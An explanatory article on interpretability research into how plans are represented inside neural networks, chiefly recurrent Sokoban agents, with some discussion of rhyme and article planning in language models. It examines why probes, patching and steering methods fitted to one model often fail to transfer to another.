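# Reading the plans of AI systems: why interpretability tools built for one model often fail on another

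## What is a plan inside a neural network, and what does it mean for a tool to transfer?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, and planning is one of its newer topics. A network that writes text or plays a game produces its output step by step. In some networks, researchers have found that information about a later step is already present and having effects well before the network reaches that step. They have built tools to read this information, but each tool is usually built for a single network and may fail or give a different answer in another.

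The choice between "a" and "an" gives a small example of planning. Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant". The article depends on the opening sound of the next word, so a model that reliably gets "an" right must have some information about "accountant" before it writes the word. (Getting "a" right proves less, because "a" is much more common and a model could write it by default.) The example comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which traced the "an" in one open model to an internal representation of the coming noun. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) likewise found that three other small models forecast the coming word and pick the article by its opening sound.

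A plan is information inside a system about its own later actions or outputs that helps to determine what it does before then. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later output, and that representation brings the output about. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the steps that lead there, as when a model writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". They contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably plays no part in producing it, and there is no backward planning.

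Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The accountant example shows no sign of the evaluation step, so two papers that both report "planning" may be describing rather different abilities.

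### Where a plan can be held

A plan is easiest to read in an explicit search tree. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has the rules of the game built in, and a hand-written search procedure expands a tree of possible continuations before each move. Anyone with access to the program can print the tree. MuZero, its successor, runs the same kind of search over a learned model of the game. Bush and colleagues classify planning agents by whether they have an explicit world model (a component that predicts what an action will lead to) and by how much of the search people wrote by hand.

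| Agent | World model | Search procedure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | explicit, known in advance | handcrafted |
| MuZero | explicit, learned | handcrafted |
| MCTSNet | explicit, known in advance | partly learned |
| I2A | explicit, learned | partly learned |
| Thinker | explicit, learned | fully learned |
| DRC | none explicit | none explicit |

Unlike the other systems, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, is model-free. Nobody gave it a world model or a search procedure, and training adjusted only a general-purpose network. If it plans at all, the plan has to be somewhere in its hidden state, the array of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step of computation to the next. A researcher has to decode those numbers because there is no search tree to print.

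Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector called the residual stream at each token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, it holds little beyond the identity of the current token. At the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns it into scores for the next token. The model can hold a plan in the layers between, and at an earlier position than the one where it is now writing, because attention lets later positions fetch information from earlier ones. The planning site is the layer and position where the model holds plan information that causally affects its output.

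Finally, a model may write its plan down in a chain of thought, the visible reasoning that many models produce before they answer. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes this from "latent planning", which takes place entirely in the activations. Written reasoning needs no decoding, but it may omit or misstate what drives the answer. A system can also hold plans in several of these places at once. For example, an agent built on a language model can hold them in both its residual stream and its notepad.

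### The basic instruments

All the instruments work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from activations. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, then picks the answer with the highest sum. If it does well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

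Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run, to see whether the output changes to match. Ma and Rui, for instance, have a model write the second line of a rhyming couplet, but replace one vector with the matching vector from a run on a couplet with a different rhyme. If the new line follows the other rhyme, the vector at that layer and position carried rhyme information that the model uses.

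A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. They usually compute it by taking the average activation over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. They then add this difference *v* to the activation *h* at some strength α, giving *h* + α*v*.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that represents an activation using a few features from a very large dictionary, ideally with one concept per feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

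A transcoder also produces sparse features, but it approximates a computation instead of re-describing a state. It takes the input to one layer's multilayer perceptron, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, and uses the features to predict the perceptron's output.

With transcoders, a researcher can draw a feature circuit, a graph showing which features influence which others and, through them, the output. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the weight on an edge is the exact amount by which one feature directly raises another, provided the model's attention patterns stay fixed.

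*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens averages over a thousand prompts how a small change in the residual stream shifts the model's output at the same position and all later ones. Applying this average to one activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. This seems well suited to reading plans, but the list doesn't show when the model would say each word, and the basic version covers only single-token concepts.

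These tools differ greatly in how much data and compute they need. A probe needs some labelled examples and patching needs pairs of prompts, whereas Ma and Rui reckon that training transcoders amounts to a second training run. Many models have no trained transcoders, which limits where researchers can look for feature circuits.

### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe does not show that a network plans. Hanna and Ameisen describe a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs many steps ahead, even though the task needs no planning.

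*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several reasons why a network may not use information that a probe can decode from its activations. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later part of the network. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the target. Or the probe may be powerful enough to compute the answer from other information in the activations, even though the network never does so.

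A probe can succeed through a subtle shortcut. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tried to decode the path that a language model had not taken in a small symbolic world. A probe could identify this path by elimination, since knowing the chosen candidate can settle which one is left. In a redesigned test that ruled out this shortcut, decoding accuracy in the main condition was 52.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks a representation of the other path. A failed probe is evidence about that probe at that site, and a different instrument might still find such a representation.

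Two controls help with the narrower question of whether the information is there. Bush and colleagues train a second set of probes on the raw picture of the board, which shows how much a probe can work out from the input alone. Barez and colleagues describe another control, which assigns random labels to the inputs and measures how well a probe learns them. A probe's score on the real property counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the score on random labels.

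Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. The clearest example for planning is Ma and Rui's study of couplets. In the largest model they tested from each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. Patching the activation at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models plan at the line break. Ma and Rui therefore reserve the term "causally active planning site" for a place where patching redirects the rhyme, and use "planning-compatible representation" when there is only probe evidence.

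Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a piece of information may change nothing because the network keeps a second copy or has another route to the same behaviour. A steering vector can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. An effect is therefore good evidence of causal influence but far from a full account of the mechanism.

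### Three senses of transfer

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* that researchers generally fit a tool to one model using labelled examples, then start from scratch for the next. Asking whether a tool transfers can therefore mean asking whether the fitted tool, the method or the result carries over to another model.

*Reusing* a tool means that the fitted tool works unchanged on a new model. In the strict sense, this is difficult because networks of different widths have activation vectors of different lengths, so a probe's weights may not fit. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the individual numbers to mean the same things. Armstrong and colleagues come closest, using a linear map to carry directions for refusal, correctness and sentiment across 110 ordered pairs of language models without any labels from the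 receiving model, though none of these directions detects a plan.

*Refitting* means that the same method works after being fitted again. Bush and colleagues did this by training new probes with the same recipe on two Sokoban agents that had different numbers of layers from the first one they studied.

*Reproducing* means that the same finding holds in the new model. Anthropic researchers had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme word early and builds the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this in Qwen3 and found that the larger models represent the rhyme ahead of time but show little sign of building the line towards it.

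A method can be successfully refit to a new model even if the original finding does not reproduce there. Ma and Rui's patching experiment ran without technical problems on Llama-3.1-70B, as it had on Gemma, but produced a different result.

Whether a tool transfers also depends on what counts as the same finding in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which two models might share a mechanism: its function, the stage of training at which it appears, its position in the network, its relations to other components, and its region of weight or activation space. Trott tracked attention heads that look back at the preceding token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. These heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps at every size, but their positions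 varied considerably more. A tool could cope with that variation if it identified the heads by what they do, but not if it looked for them in a fixed layer.

### What a plan-reading tool takes for granted

A plan-reading tool recovers a plan from a network's internal activity, or tests whether one is there. Both tasks require assumptions about what the plan is about, where it is in the network, how the network encodes it, and how it affects behaviour. Any of these assumptions can be true of one network and false of another.

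Before researchers can probe for a plan, they have to guess which concepts the agent uses to represent it. Bush and colleagues found that probes on a Sokoban agent did well when they predicted a fact about a single square, such as the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. They also trained probes on the whole hidden state of a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These had sixty-four times as many parameters but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. Someone who had looked only for a list of moves would have reported that the agent has no plan. For the bat-and-ball game Breakout, Bush and colleagues suggest that the right concept might be the set of bricks the agent plans to remove over the next ten hits.

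Those small probes also depended on an assumption about location. The DRC agent's hidden state has the same grid layout as the board, so the numbers at one grid position can describe the matching square. Bush and colleagues do not expect this to hold for networks without such a layout, where they would probe a whole layer at once. In language models the location is a token position, and the same word can be at different positions in different models. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word is one token before the line break in Qwen3 and Llama 3 but two tokens before it in Gemma 3, which handles the comma differently.

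Linear probes and steering vectors both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. This sometimes holds very well. Kim and Lee found that the distinction between vowel and consonant openings lies along a single direction of the models' word embeddings, and that after they removed this direction, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation. A concept can also be split across several features. Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen3 represents "rhymes with -ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant rather than a single feature, so they had to write special rules to find them. The features found can also vary between runs of the same tool. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, so a plan feature found by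 one autoencoder may have no counterpart in another, even for the same model.

The assumption about behaviour determines what a researcher measures after an intervention. With a couplet, the obvious check is whether the last word changes to the new rhyme, which is a fair test of forward planning. If the model also plans backward, the words before the rhyme should change to prepare for it. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on the larger Qwen3 models, steering changed the rhyme and often the words leading up to it, but the altered words made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original ones had. A researcher using a tool that scored only the final word would have found a plan but missed that the model hardly used it to write the line.

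## How are plans read out of a network that plays Sokoban?

Plan-reading tools have probably worked best on the DRC agents that play Sokoban, because the assumptions behind them about a plan's content, location, encoding and effect are all roughly right for these agents. The networks are tiny by current standards, with about 1.3 million parameters, and play only one game, but researchers can now follow a plan inside one of them from its first squares to the move it produces.

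### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and tries to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes impossible to finish unless that corner is a target. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playable area. An agent that always makes the push that looks best at the moment will fail many of them, so the game is a popular test of planning.

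Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC design in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Its main part is a ConvLSTM, a recurrent unit whose hidden state, or memory, has a spatial layout. The network updates each position in the hidden state from the positions around it, using the same small grid of weights (a kernel) everywhere.

The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times for every move. Each run is called a tick. If *i*(*t*) is the encoded board at move *t*, and *s*(*t*, *n*) is the memory after tick *n*, then

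*s*(*t*, *n*) = *f*(*i*(*t*), *s*(*t*, *n* − 1)) for *n* = 1, 2, 3,

and the memory after the third tick is the starting point for the next move. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained has an 8×8×32 memory array in each layer, or 32 numbers for every square of the board. Any one of the 32, taken across all the squares, forms a channel, which one can look at as a map of the board. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen before.

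### Probing for the plan

Bush and colleagues probed the network for concepts that a plan might consist of, watched the decoded plan develop, and then changed it to see whether the network's behaviour changed to match. For the probing, they defined two concepts, each of which labels every square UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER.

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
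- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

NEVER means that this will not happen again in the episode. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let each episode finish before labeling its boards.

The main probe, the 1x1 probe, takes as input only the 32 numbers at one position in one layer. Its score for label *k* is *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the vector of those 32 numbers and *w*ₖ is a vector of 32 learned weights. With five labels, the probe has 160 parameters, and it uses the same ones for all 64 squares. A probe this small has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

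Most squares have the label NEVER, so a probe that always predicted NEVER would be quite accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged the labels' F1 scores to get a "macro F1", in which rare labels count as much as common ones.

A 1x1 probe on the agent's second-layer memory decoded box push direction with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions. The baseline, a 1x1 probe on the raw board, scored 0 on three directions and 0.31 on the fourth. That baseline is rather weak, since a single square of the raw board shows only what is standing on it. Using a 3x3 patch for both probes raised the raw-board scores only to between 0.40 and 0.42. The memory scores rose slightly, to between 0.93 and 0.94, which suggests that most of the information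 about a square is at the matching position in memory. Agent approach direction was harder to decode, with scores of 0.82 to 0.83 for the 1x1 memory probe in the same layer.

### Watching the plan form

The plan in the network's memory can be shown by drawing the decoded label on each square as an arrow. The arrows mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues drew the arrows tick by tick, they saw some routes growing forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. They describe this as parallel bidirectional search.

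In some of the pictures, the agent also seems to evaluate its plans, which the researchers' definition of planning requires. In one level, the first decoded plan sent a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced the arrows through the corridor. In other levels, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. These are selected examples on handmade levels, so they don't show how often the agent revises a bad plan.

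The researchers also used 1,000 episodes to measure whether the plan improves before the agent acts. They held the agent still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after every tick. The decoded plan's macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. This score measures how well the decoded plan predicts what the agent later does, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it.

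A separate test links the extra ticks to solving levels. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so seals off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. If the plan grows backward from the far end one stretch at a time, longer corridors should need more ticks. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14 squares long.

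### Changing the plan

For the third step, Bush and colleagues used the probe's own weights as steering vectors. To make the agent represent square (*x*, *y*) as having label *k*, they added the vector for that label to the memory at that position:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the NEVER vector along the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with vectors from untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

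| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route | random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did far better, but the random ones succeeded more often than one might expect. For agent routes, the random vectors' results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five random probes. Some random vectors apparently disturb the short route enough that the agent takes the other one. Part of the trained vectors' success may also come from such disturbance.

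A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. It used 200 corridor levels like those described above, all of which the agent fails without extra time. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearby box out of the way, made the agent solve many of them. Damage alone would be unlikely to produce correct solutions. The effect depended on the layer, and in layer 2 the box vectors did no better than random ones.

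### Pacing and thinking time

DRC agents also get extra ticks without being forced to stay still. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion moves. They noticed that it sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to where it started without touching a box. They argue that training encourages these cycles, despite a small penalty for every move, because the plan improves while the agent walks.

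Several results support the idea that the agent moves in cycles to gain time to plan. Most cycles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push is easiest to make. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start raised its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points and removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent afterwards took the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. On hard levels, decoded plans were worse at the start of a cycle than at matching times in other episodes (an F1 of 51 against 68 per cent), but then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. The spreads of the two improvement rates overlap a good deal, so some cycles may be accidents.

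Pacing matters when reading the plan, because a plan decoded in the first few moves may be unfinished. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every episode out of their probe data for this reason. After that point, their box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They were less impressed by the earlier interventions, which used handmade levels. On standard hard levels, they report, simply adding the probe vector was not enough. Instead they made the smallest change to the activations *h* that lifted the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen value α. With *p* as the probe's weight vector, that gives

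*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *p* · *h*) / ‖*p*‖²

and they also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Even so, the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in only 49.3 per cent of cases, and the agent probe in 7.1 per cent. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. In a "best-case" count, where any of the three alternative directions would do if it avoided an obvious dead end, the figures were 82.5 and 20.7 per cent.

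### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network by hand, 32 in each layer. They found that many channels represent part of the plan directly. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They counted 59 such "path channels", of which 20 are for boxes, 10 are for the agent and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels mostly mark objects on the board, hold the next move, or have no clear meaning. The plan can be read by looking up the values in the path channels, after correcting for shifts of up to two squares between a channel's map and the board.

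Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 moves ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Until the first box has left the square, the second push appears only in a long-term channel. The label "box push direction" records only the next push off a square, so a probe trained on that label would miss the second push even though the network already represents it.

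To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the larger number of path channels could explain some of the difference, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

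Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, against 82.5 per cent for the box probe, and edits to the agent channels worked in 53.2 per cent, against 20.7 per cent for the agent probe. The probe figures are the best-case ones from the 2024 paper. The advantage is large for the agent but small for boxes, where the error ranges overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower success to their giving weight to any channel that helps them predict the plan, including some that merely correlate with it.

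The agent channels still scored much lower than the box channels because they affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box. This may also explain why agent vectors worked so well in Bush and colleagues' experiment, where the agent chose its route while walking towards the boxes.

### How a path grows

Once the channels have labels, the weights connecting them show how the network builds a plan. The first set of kernels reads the board and places starting values next to boxes, targets and the agent. Plan-extension kernels then extend paths from these values. In a "box right" channel, the forward kernel activates a square if the square to its left is active, and the backward kernel activates it if the square to its right is active. Other kernels turn a path by carrying it from one direction's channel into another's. These are weaker than the forward and backward kernels, so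 a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.

A corridor is enough to work through by hand. The agent stands at the left end, with a box on square 1, empty floor on squares 2 to 6, and a target on square 7. The box has to go right six times, so the finished plan should mark squares 1 to 6 in the "box right" channel. Suppose that all the weights are 1 and that the new value of square *x* is

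*r*′(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *r*(*x* − 1) + *r*(*x* + 1),

limited to the range from −3 to 1. The term *r*(*x* − 1) does the work of the forward kernel and *r*(*x* + 1) that of the backward kernel. The starting values are 1 on the box's square and 1 on the square just before the target. The squares with the agent and the target stay at 0, because the real network sends negative signals there to stop the path running on.

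| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first update, square 2 gets its value from the box's side and square 5 gets its value from the target's side. The two fragments of the plan meet after the second update. If the plan had grown from the box alone, it would have taken five updates.

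If a wall is now placed on square 4, with that square's value held at −3, square 3 is at 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 after one update. After two, square 2 is at 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. After three, the box's own square is at 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the plan to push right is gone. The same kernels that extended the path have pruned it, and a route in another direction can replace it.

The real network also passes these sums through several gates, and many of its kernels are shifted by a square or have an extra square or two. But the pruning does seem to work this way. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, the same change prevented pruning 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

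If two routes for a box survive, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until the stronger one wins. Length doesn't directly affect the outcome, but the network usually takes the shorter route because it connects first. To show this, researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one.

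Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent does not really search, because they could find no representation of how good each plan was. The 2025 paper argues that the path values partly represent this, since obstacles lower them, targets support them and the agent chooses the route with the strongest values. This seems to be a crude form of evaluation, though mainly of whether a route is possible. The paper does not explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan without good reason.

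### What makes this network readable

Much of this success depends on the network's design. Each square of the board has a matching position in memory, so one small probe can work for all 64 squares, and every board supplies 64 training examples. Researchers can also use this correspondence to choose where to intervene. For example, they can block a route by adding NEVER at the positions of its squares.

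Each 3×3 convolutional kernel moves information only one square at a time, so a path has to grow through intermediate stages that a probe can detect. The network also has a pooling step that spreads a summary across the whole board, but the paths grow through the kernels. Because each kernel applies the same weights at every square, understanding one kernel explains how paths extend anywhere on the board.

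The network also encodes the plan linearly, and in an unusually simple way, with single channels representing single directions. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for cleaner features by training sparse autoencoders, the tool researchers normally use to untangle a network's activations, on the 32 numbers at each square. Every interpretable feature they found already existed as a channel. For the agent's next move, the autoencoder features scored on average 5.9 points lower on F1 than the channels.

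Finally, because the network is recurrent, it keeps rewriting the same memory in the same format. Bush and colleagues could therefore fit their probes only to the last tick of each move, then use them on every earlier tick to watch the plan change. Recurrence also let them add computation without changing anything else, by holding the agent still.

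## What happened when the Sokoban method was applied to other networks and games?

The design features that make a DRC agent easy to read may be missing from other networks. Bush and colleagues think that their three steps (probing for concepts, watching the plan form and intervening on it) could work on any model-free agent, but the way they carried them out relies on two assumptions. The first is that the network holds information about a square at the matching position in its activations (spatial localization). They expect this to be true of some other agents, such as convolutional networks that play Atari games, but probably not of agents built from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), such as those that control simulated robot bodies. Every unit in an MLP layer receives input from every unit in the layer before it, so no unit belongs to a particular place. The second assumption is that the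 network encodes the concepts linearly. If it does not, they suggest non-linear probes.

### New training runs

Channel labels don't carry over even when the same design is trained again, because nothing in training ties a direction to a particular channel number. Taufeeque and colleagues had labelled the channels of their DRC(3,3) by hand. For four further training runs, they wrote an automatic procedure that measures how well each channel predicts box or agent moves in each direction, trying different spatial shifts and both signs. It labels a channel if the AUC is above 0.95. AUC is the chance that a square where the move will happen has a higher value than a square where it will not. On the original network, the procedure agreed only moderately well with the hand labels, with an F1 of 73.7 per cent for box and agent channels.

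The procedure found 28 to 36 path channels in each new network, some short-term and some long-term. The weights between these channels contained the same forward and backward extension kernels as in the first network, and in most of the networks the channels for different directions suppressed each other. The comparison covers only labels and weights, so the evidence that path channels control behaviour comes only from the first network.

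Bush and colleagues needed new probes even for a single agent at different points in its training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million moves, up to 50 million, and trained new probes on each copy. The probes' labels depend on the agent's later moves, which change as it learns. Most of the improvement in the probes' scores came early in training, when the agent also began to solve extra levels if given time to think.

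### Larger boards

A DRC's convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but its final stage is an MLP that accepts only the 10×10 boards used in training (8×8 plus the outer walls). In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with four probes, one for each direction, which predict the next move from the third layer's activations at a single square. A short formula with learned weights then combines their outputs across the whole board into one move. The formula was 83 per cent accurate on the levels used to fit it and 77.9 per cent accurate on new medium-difficulty levels.

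With this replacement, the network could play boards it previously could not take as input. On levels from a public collection, it solved 64 of the 484 larger than 10 squares in both dimensions and 38 of the 203 larger in one. It solved only 221 of the 486 within the original size, so many of the failures on large boards may have little to do with size. Simple zigzag levels are a cleaner test of the effect of size. The network solved them up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however much thinking time it had.

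Taufeeque and colleagues later used the path channels to find out why. On a 40×40 level, they saw the path values fade after 10 to 15 squares, so the plan could not extend far enough to connect a distant box to its target. They multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, after which the network solved zigzags up to 25×25 and another test level at sizes up to 40×40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in its appendix the factor that works is 1.2, and a network scaled by 1.4 gets stuck in a loop with chaotic activations.) The repair's success suggests that the channels mean the same thing on large boards as on small ones. This is the only case here in which a fitted tool worked unchanged, but the network was the same and only the inputs were new.

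### Networks of different depth

The simplest relative of DRC(3,3) is DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. Taufeeque and colleagues refitted their box probe to it and got an F1 of 72.3 per cent on medium-difficulty levels. The probe predicted near-future pushes well but was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe at predicting distant ones. This probably reflects a limitation of the agent, which also does badly on levels that need long plans. As in the larger network, the decoded plan improved with extra thinking time, and most of the early pacing disappeared when the agent got that time without having to move.

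Bush and colleagues ran all three steps on two other variants, training each for 100 million moves. The method worked much as before on DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks per move and solved 84.9 per cent of new levels. The 1x1 probes did far better than probes on the raw board, and the decoded plan improved over 45 extra ticks. Adding probe vectors usually redirected the agent. It redirected boxes less reliably, but still much more often than adding random vectors did.

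DRC(9,1) has nine layers and runs them once per move. It solved 94.2 per cent of new levels, but probes could robustly decode box push direction only at layers 6, 7 and 8, and agent approach direction only at layers 8 and 9. A researcher who had looked only at layer 3, where the interventions on DRC(3,3) had worked best, would have seen little sign of a plan. The probe vectors also had to be four times as strong as for DRC(3,3) to change the agent's behaviour.

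Interventions on DRC(9,1) generally worked best at the layers where probes were most accurate. Box interventions were an exception, working much better at layer 6 than at layer 8 even though the layer-8 probe was somewhat more accurate. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network represents its box plans at all three layers but changes them only at layer 6. If so, a researcher who chose a layer by its probe score could read the plan there, but editing it would have less effect.

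More recently, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) used the probes to compare networks in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They asked whether a network that carries its state from one move to the next can work with fewer layers. They trained Sokoban agents with 1, 2, 4 and 8 ConvLSTM layers, giving the shallower ones more "experts" (sub-networks that work in parallel within a layer) so that each agent did about the same amount of computation per move. On each network's final representation, they trained 3x3 probes for the agent's movements, and set each probe's threshold so that about 93 per cent of the directions it predicted were correct. They then compared recall, the share of the agent's future movements that the probe found.

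The four-layer agent had higher recall at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. The one-layer agent also narrowed the gap to the eight-layer agent but didn't quite close it. Anokhin and colleagues think the shallower agents make up for doing less planning per move by continuing to plan on later moves. This fits the earlier finding that DRC plans improve over time. But the researchers didn't probe for box movements or intervene, so the decoded plans could differ in how much they affect behaviour.

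### Networks without recurrence

A residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. The ResNets in these studies have no memory between moves, so they must compute any plan from scratch at each move. Researchers also cannot give them extra time to compute, and must look for the plan developing from block to block instead of from tick to tick.

Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks on Sokoban. The network has no recurrence, but it keeps the board's layout through every block and has 32 channels, so they could use 1x1 probes of the same form. The probes' scores for box movements rose until about layer 10 and then fell, while those for agent movements rose until about layer 16. The researchers infer that the network first works out how the boxes should move and then how the agent has to move to push them. They also drew the decoded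 box plans for four levels. In two of these, the network had a successful plan by layer 10, and some of the partial plans again seemed to grow from both ends.

The interventions again needed vectors four times as strong. They were very successful at the first layer, even though the probes were less accurate there than at later layers. The best layer for changing this network's plan is therefore several layers before the best layer for reading it. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan at the first layer and refines it afterwards, so the early version is easy to change. Another possible explanation is that 23 further blocks can still build on a change made at the first layer, while a late intervention has to overcome a plan that the network has largely finished.

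Taufeeque and colleagues studied a different ResNet, with nine blocks. A box probe using the activations of all the blocks at once reached an F1 of 84.5 per cent, about as good as their probe on DRC(3,3). The best probe on a single layer reached only 63.9 per cent. They infer that different layers compute different parts of the plan. If so, probing one layer at a time would greatly understate how much of the plan the network computes. They tested only prediction on this network, so their results don't show that the ResNet acts on what the probe decodes.

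### A different game

Bush and colleagues also tried the method on a different game, Mini PacMan, with the same network architecture. They trained a DRC(3,3) to walk through a 13×13 maze, eating food and avoiding ghosts. When they probed for agent approach direction, they found little evidence that the agent represented it. One might expect the method to transfer more easily to this agent than to a ResNet, because its memory is laid out like its board, as the Sokoban agent's is.

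The rules of the game suggest a likely reason. In Sokoban, the agent never returns to most squares, and the episode ends once the boxes are in place. In Mini PacMan, every open square starts with food on it, and the agent has to eat all of it to finish a level, after which the maze refills. The agent will therefore visit nearly every square if it survives, and the direction from which it next enters a distant square may depend on where the ghosts go. An agent could plan its next few turns well without representing which distant squares it will visit or how it will enter them.

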